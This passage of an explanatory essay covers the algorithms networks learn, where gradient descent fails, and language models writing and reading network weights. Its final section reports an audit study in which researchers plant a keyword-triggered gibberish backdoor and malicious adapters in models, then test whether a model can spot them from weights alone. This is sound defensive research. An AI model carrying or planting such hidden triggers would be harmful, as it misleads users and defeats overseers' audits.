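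Some of the same researchers then questioned whether training ever produces the clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both, the signals entering the middle layer formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. A clock would have kept the signals on the rim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

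Re-examination has not changed the account of the circles at the start and the scores at the end. The account of the steps in between has changed repeatedly, even though the network has one layer and the task takes one line of code. Whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Similarly, two programmers can implement the same sorting method in different code.

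Researchers can also miss a simple algorithm by looking at the numbers in the wrong order. For multiplication modulo a prime, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks use all frequencies equally, rather than only a few as they do for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Nguyen wrote each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base, ordered the numbers by exponent, and found that the networks use only a few frequencies here too. Multiplying numbers written this way means adding their exponents, called discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

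Nguyen trained a network on multiplication modulo 113. Sorting the numbers by their exponents revealed four frequencies in what had looked like noise, and 496 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer responded mainly to one frequency each. None of them did when the numbers were in ordinary order. So the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents, which it adds as angles on circles. The same mechanism appeared for ten different primes and in about 80% of training runs from different random starting weights, but the other 20% of runs are still unexplained.

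### How language models add

Explanations of larger systems are partial, because nobody can check a language model on every input and its weights serve many tasks at once. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another finds the last digit using what amounts to a memorized table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the model's developers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and had separately learned to add by being trained to predict the right number.

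The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like addition. For example, the entry becomes active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the developers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the entry helps calculate the year and isn't just active during the calculation.

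Four other language models also seem to combine partial rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the neurons that mattered most for simple addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the problem 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even or when an operand falls in a certain range, and many of them slightly raise the score of the correct answer, 158. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the behavior, and 91% of these fitted a rule that people could describe. Accuracy started at 95%, and switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced it by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule applied to.

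Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorization and a general algorithm. The heuristics also explain some of the model's errors. On average, problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but the combined effect of those neurons in favor of the right answer was weaker. In the one model whose training history they could follow, the heuristics accumulated gradually, without the late switch from memorization to a general method that occurred in the small networks.

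*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a more orderly algorithm in Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of one of Nikankin and colleagues' models. When asked which month is six months after August, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It represents the months on a circle but doesn't find the answer by moving around it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. They did the same with questions that the model gets wrong, such as which month is 20 months after October. In 63% of these cases, the model gave the correct sum, so it had often added correctly and failed only when converting the number to a month.

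Just 28 neurons in one layer do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into groups, each of which works on a circle with its own period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Goodfire's companion article, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, works through 6 + 8. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. Circles with longer periods, up to 100, distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. However, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size before moving points on them changed the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

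The two accounts of Llama overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even sums can be described as a heuristic on its own or as part of a remainder system when considered with the rest of its group. The studies also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues included all four operations and results up to 1,000, so Llama could use a neat mechanism for small sums and a messier one for everything else.

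### Counting characters and pushing boxes

Language models also learn tasks that people do by eye. Much of their training text has lines of fixed width, so to predict a line break, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit, and it has to do this from tokens rather than letters on a page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. The model counts the characters so far in the line, subtracts that count from the line width and compares the result with the length of the next word. A programmer would write the same steps, but the model carries them out very differently.

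The model stores the character count as a position along a twisting curve in six dimensions, whereas a programmer would store it as a single number. A straight line would need very large numbers to keep 150 counts far enough apart, or it would lose precision. A curve can keep them apart without such large numbers. Several attention heads, the parts of the model that draw information from earlier text, build the curve together. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and corrects it for unusually long or short tokens.

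Other heads do the subtraction. The model has a second curve for line width, and each of these heads rotates one curve against the other so that they match when the count is slightly less than the width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. In the last step, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and one flat boundary separates "fits" from "doesn't fit". Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the six dimensions that hold the count, which made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the stored count with other values, which changed whether the model broke the line.

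Sutton lists search and learning as separate methods, but in a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban, learning produced something like search. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, without any built-in procedure for looking ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered it in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network stores its plan as a set of maps, one for each direction of movement. A high value at a square means that the network plans to push a box there in that direction.

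Learned filters then extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, allowing an alternative to form. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. Searching from both ends and backing out of dead ends are standard techniques in computer science, but this network learned them in training.

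### Are any of these algorithms new?

An algorithm can be new in at least three senses. Nobody may have written it down before, experts may find it surprising, or experts may be able to learn from it. Which cases count as new depends on the sense used.

| Learned algorithm | Had nobody written it down? | Did it surprise experts? | Did experts in the task learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition on circles, multiplication by exponents | No, the mathematics is old | Yes, as something a network would use | Not shown |
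| Pizza addition | Apparently | Yes | Not shown |
| Addition in Claude and Llama | Only in this combination | Yes | Not shown |
| Line-breaking with curves | Apparently | Yes | Not shown |
| Planning in Sokoban | No, the search methods are standard | Not shown | Not shown |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Largely | Yes, grandmasters missed some of the moves | Yes |

Much of the mathematics in these networks is far older than neural networks, including the angle identities, discrete logarithms, remainder systems and the rectangle rule for areas. Even Llama's circles, which Goodfire admits look "alien", are a form of Fourier decomposition, a common technique. Among the arithmetic cases, the pizza method has the best claim to being new because Zhong and colleagues could find no earlier description of it, but its parts are also familiar.

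Surprise is a weaker test because it depends on what people expected. Here, people were mostly surprised to find the method inside a network, and a mathematician who knows the method may see nothing odd in it. It looks strange largely because of the operations a network has available. A programmer would have little reason to add 5 and 9 with cosines, but they are a convenient way for a network built from multiplications, sums and ReLU to handle numbers that wrap around.

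Selection also biases the solved cases towards known mathematics, because researchers recognize an algorithm by matching it to mathematics they know. Multiplication modulo a prime looked structureless until Nguyen tried the right ordering. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the categories of heuristic they used, and the neurons that fitted no category showed no clear pattern. Interpretability methods so far explain only a small part of what a large model does, and the rest could contain more novelty than the solved cases or just more heuristics.

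AlphaZero offers the best evidence on the third test. Humans already knew much of what it learned. As Nanda and colleagues recount, earlier work found that it picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for what else it knew by searching its activations for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

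Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new ones, but the group was small, and practice with this kind of puzzle may explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters learned from example positions, without a written rule, so experts may be able to pick up part of a learned algorithm before anyone can describe it.

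## What does gradient descent fail to find?

Training gave small networks a complete method for modular addition, but on some tasks it finds no method that works. There may be no setting of the network's weights that gives the right answers, or such a setting may exist but training doesn't reach it.

The rectangle sorter's formula, a × width + b × height, can illustrate a failure of representation. Suppose it must give squares a positive score and all other rectangles a negative one. A 1-by-1 square needs a + b to be positive. Rectangles of 2 by 1 and 1 by 2 need 2a + b and a + 2b to be negative, so their sum must be negative too. But that sum is 3(a + b), which is positive. No weights satisfy all three conditions, so more data and longer training can't help. When training fails to find a solution that the network could represent, a bigger network may not help, and researchers have to change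 the data, the objective or the training method. The two failures are easy to confuse because the error stops falling in both cases.

### Too few steps in a row

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions at once. This suits tasks that split into independent parts, but it is a problem when each step needs the result of the previous one, because the network can only perform a limited number of steps in a row. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but extra people help little with a hard one, because each blank depends on others.

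One example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, eight fixed rules determine each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Nobody knows a general way to find a cell's value after 1,000 ticks without working through the rows in order. A shallow network could make up for its missing layers with extra width, but the width would have to grow exponentially.

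The formal argument is that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve. Rule 110 lies outside this class if a widely believed but unproved conjecture is true. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call transformers "provably incapable" of solving such problems in general, but the proof relies on that conjecture. The proof also concerns the worst case, and they accept that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

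A language model avoids the limit when it uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before its answer. The model reads back each token it writes, so every token adds another pass through all the layers. A 60-layer model that writes 500 tokens goes through 30,000 layers in sequence. Diffusion models also repeat their computation, removing noise over many rounds to produce an image or text, but under the paper's assumptions they remain in TC⁰ no matter how many rounds they use.

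The total number of operations is an incomplete measure of compute. In a simulated humanoid control task, an 8-layer network did better than a 4-layer network that was 16 times as wide. Extra compute that only makes a network wider may do little for a task that needs more steps.

### Parity: a solution that training can't reach

In the parity problem, someone secretly picks a subset of the input bits. The answer to each input is whether the chosen bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and the learner has to work out the rule from examples. With two bits, there are three possible subsets, apart from the empty one:

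| Input | Only bit 1 counts | Only bit 2 counts | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | even | even | even |
| 01 | even | odd | odd |
| 10 | odd | even | odd |
| 11 | odd | odd | even |

Any two columns agree on exactly two of the four inputs, so a learner that guesses the wrong column still gives the right answer half the time, the same as a coin toss. A nearly correct guess does no better. If three bits count and the learner guesses that only bits 1 and 2 do, its answer is wrong whenever bit 3 is a one, which is half the time. If odd is written as −1 and even as 1, the average product of two different parities is zero, so they are uncorrelated.

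This leaves gradient descent with almost nothing to follow. For squared error, the slope for each weight is the average of the error times the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the target part of the error depends on the secret subset. All the information about the subset is therefore in one number per weight, the correlation between the correct parity and that rate of change. Uncorrelated parities are like perpendicular directions, and no function can point strongly along all of them. If the rates have an average squared size of G², they share it among 2ⁿ parities for n bits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove the resulting bound:

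variance of the gradient across possible subsets ≤ G² / 2ⁿ

With 30 bits, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible inputs, so changing the secret subset typically changes the gradient by about G/33,000. To detect such a small difference, a learner would need a batch of roughly a billion random examples, about as many as there are possible inputs.

The bound doesn't depend on the architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network wide enough to represent every parity, but with inputs of around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other families of functions that are nearly independent of each other.

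A weak gradient doesn't by itself prove that learning is impossible. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from gradients on a list of random inputs. The formal impossibility results therefore assume that the learner sees only averaged gradients with small errors. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves one such result for a finite set of examples. Its setting is close to how people train networks in practice, but the result doesn't cover every procedure that uses gradients.

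Gaussian elimination, a hand-designed method, solves the same problem easily. With three bits, the unknowns are v₁, v₂ and v₃, each equal to 1 if its bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example shows whether a sum of these unknowns is odd or even. If the input 110 gives odd, then v₁ + v₂ is odd. If 011 gives odd, then v₂ + v₃ is odd, and if 010 gives even, then v₂ is 0. So v₁ and v₃ are both 1, which means bits 1 and 3 count. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine which bits count with probability at least 99.9%, and the number of steps grows only with the cube of the number of bits.

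Elimination succeeds because it combines individual examples exactly, while gradient descent averages over them. But a few wrong labels would ruin the calculation. Researchers believe parity with noisy labels is hard for every method, so elimination isn't a better general-purpose learner.

Parity also becomes easier when only a few bits matter. If the learner knows that three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible subsets instead of about 10¹⁵. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on problems with up to 30 bits, where only two to four mattered. Nearly all the designs could learn these problems within 100,000 steps. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

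Barak and colleagues show that training gradually picks out the relevant bits, rather than searching at random until it gets lucky. The gradients for these bits differ slightly from the others, and training amplifies the difference long before it affects accuracy. A random search would have succeeded unusually early in some of the million runs, but none did. The time needed also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw. The number of steps still grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, where n is the number of input bits and k is the number of relevant ones, so training soon becomes too slow as k grows.

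### Long multiplication

Multiplication is a more natural test than parity because nobody designed it to defeat gradient descent. In 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column, with the carry, gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. With two four-digit numbers, a middle digit depends on up to four products in its own column and, through the carry, on every product in the columns to its right.

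Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplication problems. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four digits between the first and the hundreds. A 12-layer network did no better.

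The same two-layer design got every test problem right after a different training method, implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the written working, which the researchers then removed a few tokens at a time until only the problem and answer remained. The design can therefore represent a solution. In the successful version, the first layer pairs up digits and stores their products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collects the products needed for each answer digit. Standard training converged to weights without these long-range connections.

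Bai and colleagues say that scaling doesn't help, but they also cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that reached 95%. More recent evidence also suggests that size matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of four-digit multiplications without writing any steps, after seeing ten solved examples. That model has roughly 400 billion weights, though a two-layer model can solve the task perfectly.

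### Finding a route

Searching a graph is a basic part of planning and proof. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task. Each network received a list of one-way links between points, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a route. Most randomly generated graphs require looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on longer searches. A six-layer network became nearly perfect when trained on 883 million examples in which every search distance was equally common and shortcuts didn't work.

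The network had learned to search from every point at once. Its description of each point includes a list of points reachable from it. If 3 is on the list for point 1, and 5 is on the list for point 3, the next layer can add 5 to the list for point 1. The lists can double in size with each layer, so the task needs far fewer steps in a row than it seems to. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar result for depth-first search, which follows one path and backs up at dead ends. Each layer beyond the second doubles how far a transformer can look ahead before each move.

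With network size fixed, however, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks didn't consistently need less training to succeed. Writing out the steps of a depth-first search made the task easier, but the networks still struggled on larger graphs. All of these networks were tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

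*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) suggests one reason why the choice of training examples matters so much. In it, Ye, Fu and colleagues studied the simpler question of whether two points are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it when no shortest route is longer than 3ᴸ links, or nine links for two layers. If most training graphs are within this limit, training finds the general algorithm. Graphs beyond it push the network towards a crude guess based on how many links each point has. The network then makes the same guess on easier graphs, so a limit on what it can represent leads to a failure of training. Removing the hard graphs from training solved the problem in their experiments, with both standard and simplified transformers.

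### Orbits without gravity

Training sometimes succeeds at its task but not in the way researchers hoped. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). The researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its outputs.

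In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

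The network only had to predict positions, which does not require Newton's law. Johannes Kepler predicted them by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether design choices decide which approach a transformer learns. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which ones were neighbors. The new study used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. When the network was given 100 past positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

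When the researchers let it see only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly instead (about 0.999). For short time steps, this follows from the physics:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms are given, so the network only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law has this form. The version that fit ellipses, which is Kepler's method, also predicted orbits more accurately, the measure used in training, because using many positions averages out noise.

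### How much human design do the remedies bring back?

Most of the remedies split the problem into a series of smaller ones, each with a stronger gradient. If the answer to a parity problem depends on eight of 16 bits, there are 12,870 possible subsets of that size, but only 120 pairs of bits. Kim and Suzuki combine the relevant bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until they reach the answer. Each intermediate parity has its own target, so training has to find only one pair for each. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in one gradient step if it also receives the correct intermediate results during training.

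However, whoever writes those intermediate results must already know the secret subset, so the network learns to carry out a solution that someone else found. This matters less for multiplication, because a short program can write unlimited worked examples, but people still have to supply the school method and make its steps small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer network learned to break multiplications into simple products but still scored 0% on multi-digit problems, because the last line required it to add as many as nine numbers at once.

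Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a milder form of this help in 2017, in which people only had to know which intermediate question to ask. Their networks received sets of pictures of sloping lines and had to classify the number of downward slopes in each set as odd or even. The networks learned far faster when they also received the correct label for each picture. Without those labels, they made no visible progress once the sets were large enough, even with eight times as many training steps.

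*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn parity with written steps and then do without them. Training removes the written steps one level of the pairing at a time, and one layer takes over each level, so eight secret bits need three layers and three training stages. This helps explain why implicit chain of thought worked for multiplication, although the proof covers only parity and relies on a layout designed to match the pairing.

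Changing the objective can require less detail than providing written steps. Bai and colleagues added a second loss that rewarded their multiplication network for tracking each column's total, including the carry. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 99% without any written steps. But they knew what to reward only because they had reverse-engineered a network that already worked. They also say the fix is specific to multiplication.

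Starting with easier tasks leaves more to training, since people choose the order of the examples but not the steps of the algorithm. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a network that searches trees for a goal. After training only on trees one level deep, the network did badly on deeper ones because it had not learned to back out of dead ends. Adding trees two levels deep taught it that skill, which also worked on deeper trees. But the designers also chose which weights to freeze between the two stages. A related approach applies the same trained layers repeatedly, which adds steps without adding weights. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that extra repetitions help on harder graphs, but only up to a point.

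The smallest change was to put a space between digits. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication without written steps. Three runs with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers right, compared with 1% for a single run without spaces. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the network somewhere to work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. They haven't yet ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow. If the result holds up, some apparent limits of training could be due to how the data was formatted.

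In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) goes much further and argues that multiplication is hard only because of how researchers present it. Wei arranged the products of individual bits on a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells. A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of two to six bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly in every test. Transformers trained on the same grid failed on longer numbers. But the successful network learned only a small rule within a hand-designed algorithm. Wei had worked out the products in advance, chosen the layout and trained the network on the correct result of each step.

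Language models now avoid many of these failures by using tools. A model that can run code can multiply with ordinary arithmetic, find routes with a standard search program and solve noiseless parity by Gaussian elimination. The model still relies on learned abilities to recognize the problem and choose the right program, but a hand-designed algorithm does the calculation.

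## Can network weights be written instead of trained?

As the long multiplication example showed, training can fail to find a solution that a network is able to represent. A designer could in principle skip training and write the solution into the weights. This idea is as old as neural networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts built small networks that carried out logical operations, choosing each connection themselves, as Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*.

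In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues automated this work with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. For example, a program might compute, at each letter of a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xaxb", one layer marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0. An attention head then averages the marks so far, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. Tracr stores each intermediate value in its own part of the list of numbers that describes a token, so the steps don't interfere.

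Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings they already knew. Tracr requires someone to write the program in RASP, but *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) points out that a language model can now start from an ordinary description of the task instead.

### A Breakout player in one reply

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had written all 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. Astra had the rules and source code of a miniature version on a 10-by-10 grid. It wrote the weights in one reply, without tools, so it could not run code, train the network or watch it play. The network averaged 517 points, while a network of the same architecture scored 25 after 500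 million steps of training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

A team at the Alan Turing Institute started a three-day replication the next day. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that three new Breakout networks written by Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't recalling a network from its training data, they invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. A network for standard Breakout scored almost nothing on either, but the networks Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both.

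Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the original scores for Breakout and two other miniature Atari games, Seaquest and Asterix:

| Game | Written (original) | Written (replication average) | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 457 | 16 | 25 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 6 | 89 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 26 | 55 |

The written weights beat the trained ones by a wide margin at Breakout, but the trained baseline is probably weak. Goworek and colleagues cite a tuned version of PPO that reached about 679 on the same miniature game. The set-up and scoring may differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to doubt that writing weights beats good training, even at Breakout.

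The written network is very different from a trained one. In the original, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks.

Astra gave the second layer incoming weights from the hundreds up to 1,000, so its units work like on/off switches. For example, a tanh unit turns 0.5 into 0.46, but if a weight of 200 first multiplies the 0.5 to 100, the output is almost exactly 1. In the PPO network, nearly all the weights are in use, with a median size of 0.08 and a maximum below 9.

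Goworek and colleagues then had Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 separately translate an Astra network back into Python. The two models could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network is therefore a compiled program in the same sense as Tracr's output, except that a language model also designed the program.

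Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, had reached the same conclusion from the original post, but complained that the post lacked an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. In the replication, which includes that comparison, every model's Python programs scored higher than its networks, and Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. The ability to write programs also came first. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. The improvement by the autumn was in translating strategies into weights.

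### Tasks with and without a short program

Mehta and colleagues tested writing weights on a wider range of tasks. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of small transformers in code, check their accuracy, and revise them 30 to 50 times without any training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. Standard training had failed at multiplication with both two and twelve layers. The comparison isn't exact, because Claude could also change the architecture.

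The solutions were mostly textbook algorithms. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, Claude used a method that repeatedly replaces the pair with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. Three ReLU units are enough for each step:

|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

min(A, B) = ReLU(B) − ReLU(B − A)

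The network repeats this block 1,000 times, which covers the three-digit numbers in the test. Across the 13 tasks, the smallest fully accurate network had a median of 166 weights.

Results were worse on the language tasks. To judge whether a film review is positive, Claude wrote detectors for 1,515 word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". This performed reasonably well, as did the networks for two other tasks. On the fourth task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

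Recognizing handwritten digits is the clearest case of a task with no known short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier under the same conditions as the Breakout network, with one reply, no tools and no images. Its three networks classified 56%, 47% and 46% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. They recognized most 0s and 1s, but only about a fifth of the 9s. A template classifier, which averages the training images of each digit and compares new images with those averages, got 82%. A trained network with the same architecture as Astra's got 97%.

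However, this test changed two things at once. Nobody can state in a few rules what makes a 9, and Astra also had no data, whereas for Breakout it had the complete source code. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) supplied some of the missing information. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 50 attempts at writing a convolutional network with 5,994 weights. After each attempt, it saw the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 training images, and which digits the network had confused. The rules forbade fitting and automated search. The final networks from three runs classified 91%, 88% and 91% of new images correctly.

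So written weights can exceed 50% accuracy, but much of the gain came from data. The best run began with hand-drawn templates at 71%. It then spent 22 of its 50 steps taking measurements from the training images, and Claude eventually rebuilt the classifier from those measurements. Writing weights this way is a slow kind of training. The gradient-based optimizer Adam reaches about the same accuracy in 50 steps, each of which takes a fraction of a second on a network this small.

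These experiments suggest that writing weights works where somebody already knows a short program for the task. Otherwise the information has to come from examples, and gradient descent is much better at extracting it. Kundu's replication fits this account. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote or repaired networks for control problems such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, and every network implemented a textbook controller.

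### Reading weights that training set

Takehi and colleagues also claimed that Astra can tell what a trained network does from its weights alone. Astra named the game for each of four networks with 17,253 weights. In the replication, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 12 out of 12 right and fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the weights.

A simple plot shows much of the same information. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to add up the size of the first-layer weights at each grid cell. In the resulting picture, Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze is plainly visible. If nothing appears in a cell during training, the gradients for its weights are zero and the weights stay small, so the first layer maps where things appeared. The prompt had also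 labeled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "obstacles".

Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games they chose themselves, to see whether Astra could recover more than a map. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a hole and hits the mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but incorrectly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid dodges bullets from a ship, and Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. It did better in one of three runs on a shooting game. Because the player never left the middle row, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move, and correctly suggested that they fire.

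When a network's weights aren't enough to determine an answer, models tend to fall back on familiar ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers without naming the images or classes. Claude mistook a satellite photograph classifier with 99.6% accuracy for an animal classifier. It labeled one output "frog" because of a feature that responds most to trees. Ahmed also rearranged the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs. Claude still grouped the correct four outputs together, but named them according to the usual order instead of recognizing them as vehicles. Kundu found a similar habit when Claude examined small language models. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although the models had trained on three different kinds of text. In every run, however,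 it correctly identified a component that copies earlier text.

These limits matter for auditing, where an inspector wants to find hidden behavior without running the model. The Turing Institute team trained a language model with 190 million weights to produce gibberish whenever its input contains a secret keyword. Given only the weights of this model and a clean one, Astra picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs. When the poisoned model was instead made by giving the clean one a little extra training, Astra picked correctly in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

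Given pairs of adapters (small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior), Astra also picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would rarely do that well, but all the cases used the same four adapters. With adapters that hid a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance. It did not find the trigger or describe the harmful behavior in any of these tests, so an auditor would learn only which model to investigate. In the 10 successful runs, its evidence was that a few rare tokens had changed from their starting values. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

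### Constructed weights are easier to work with

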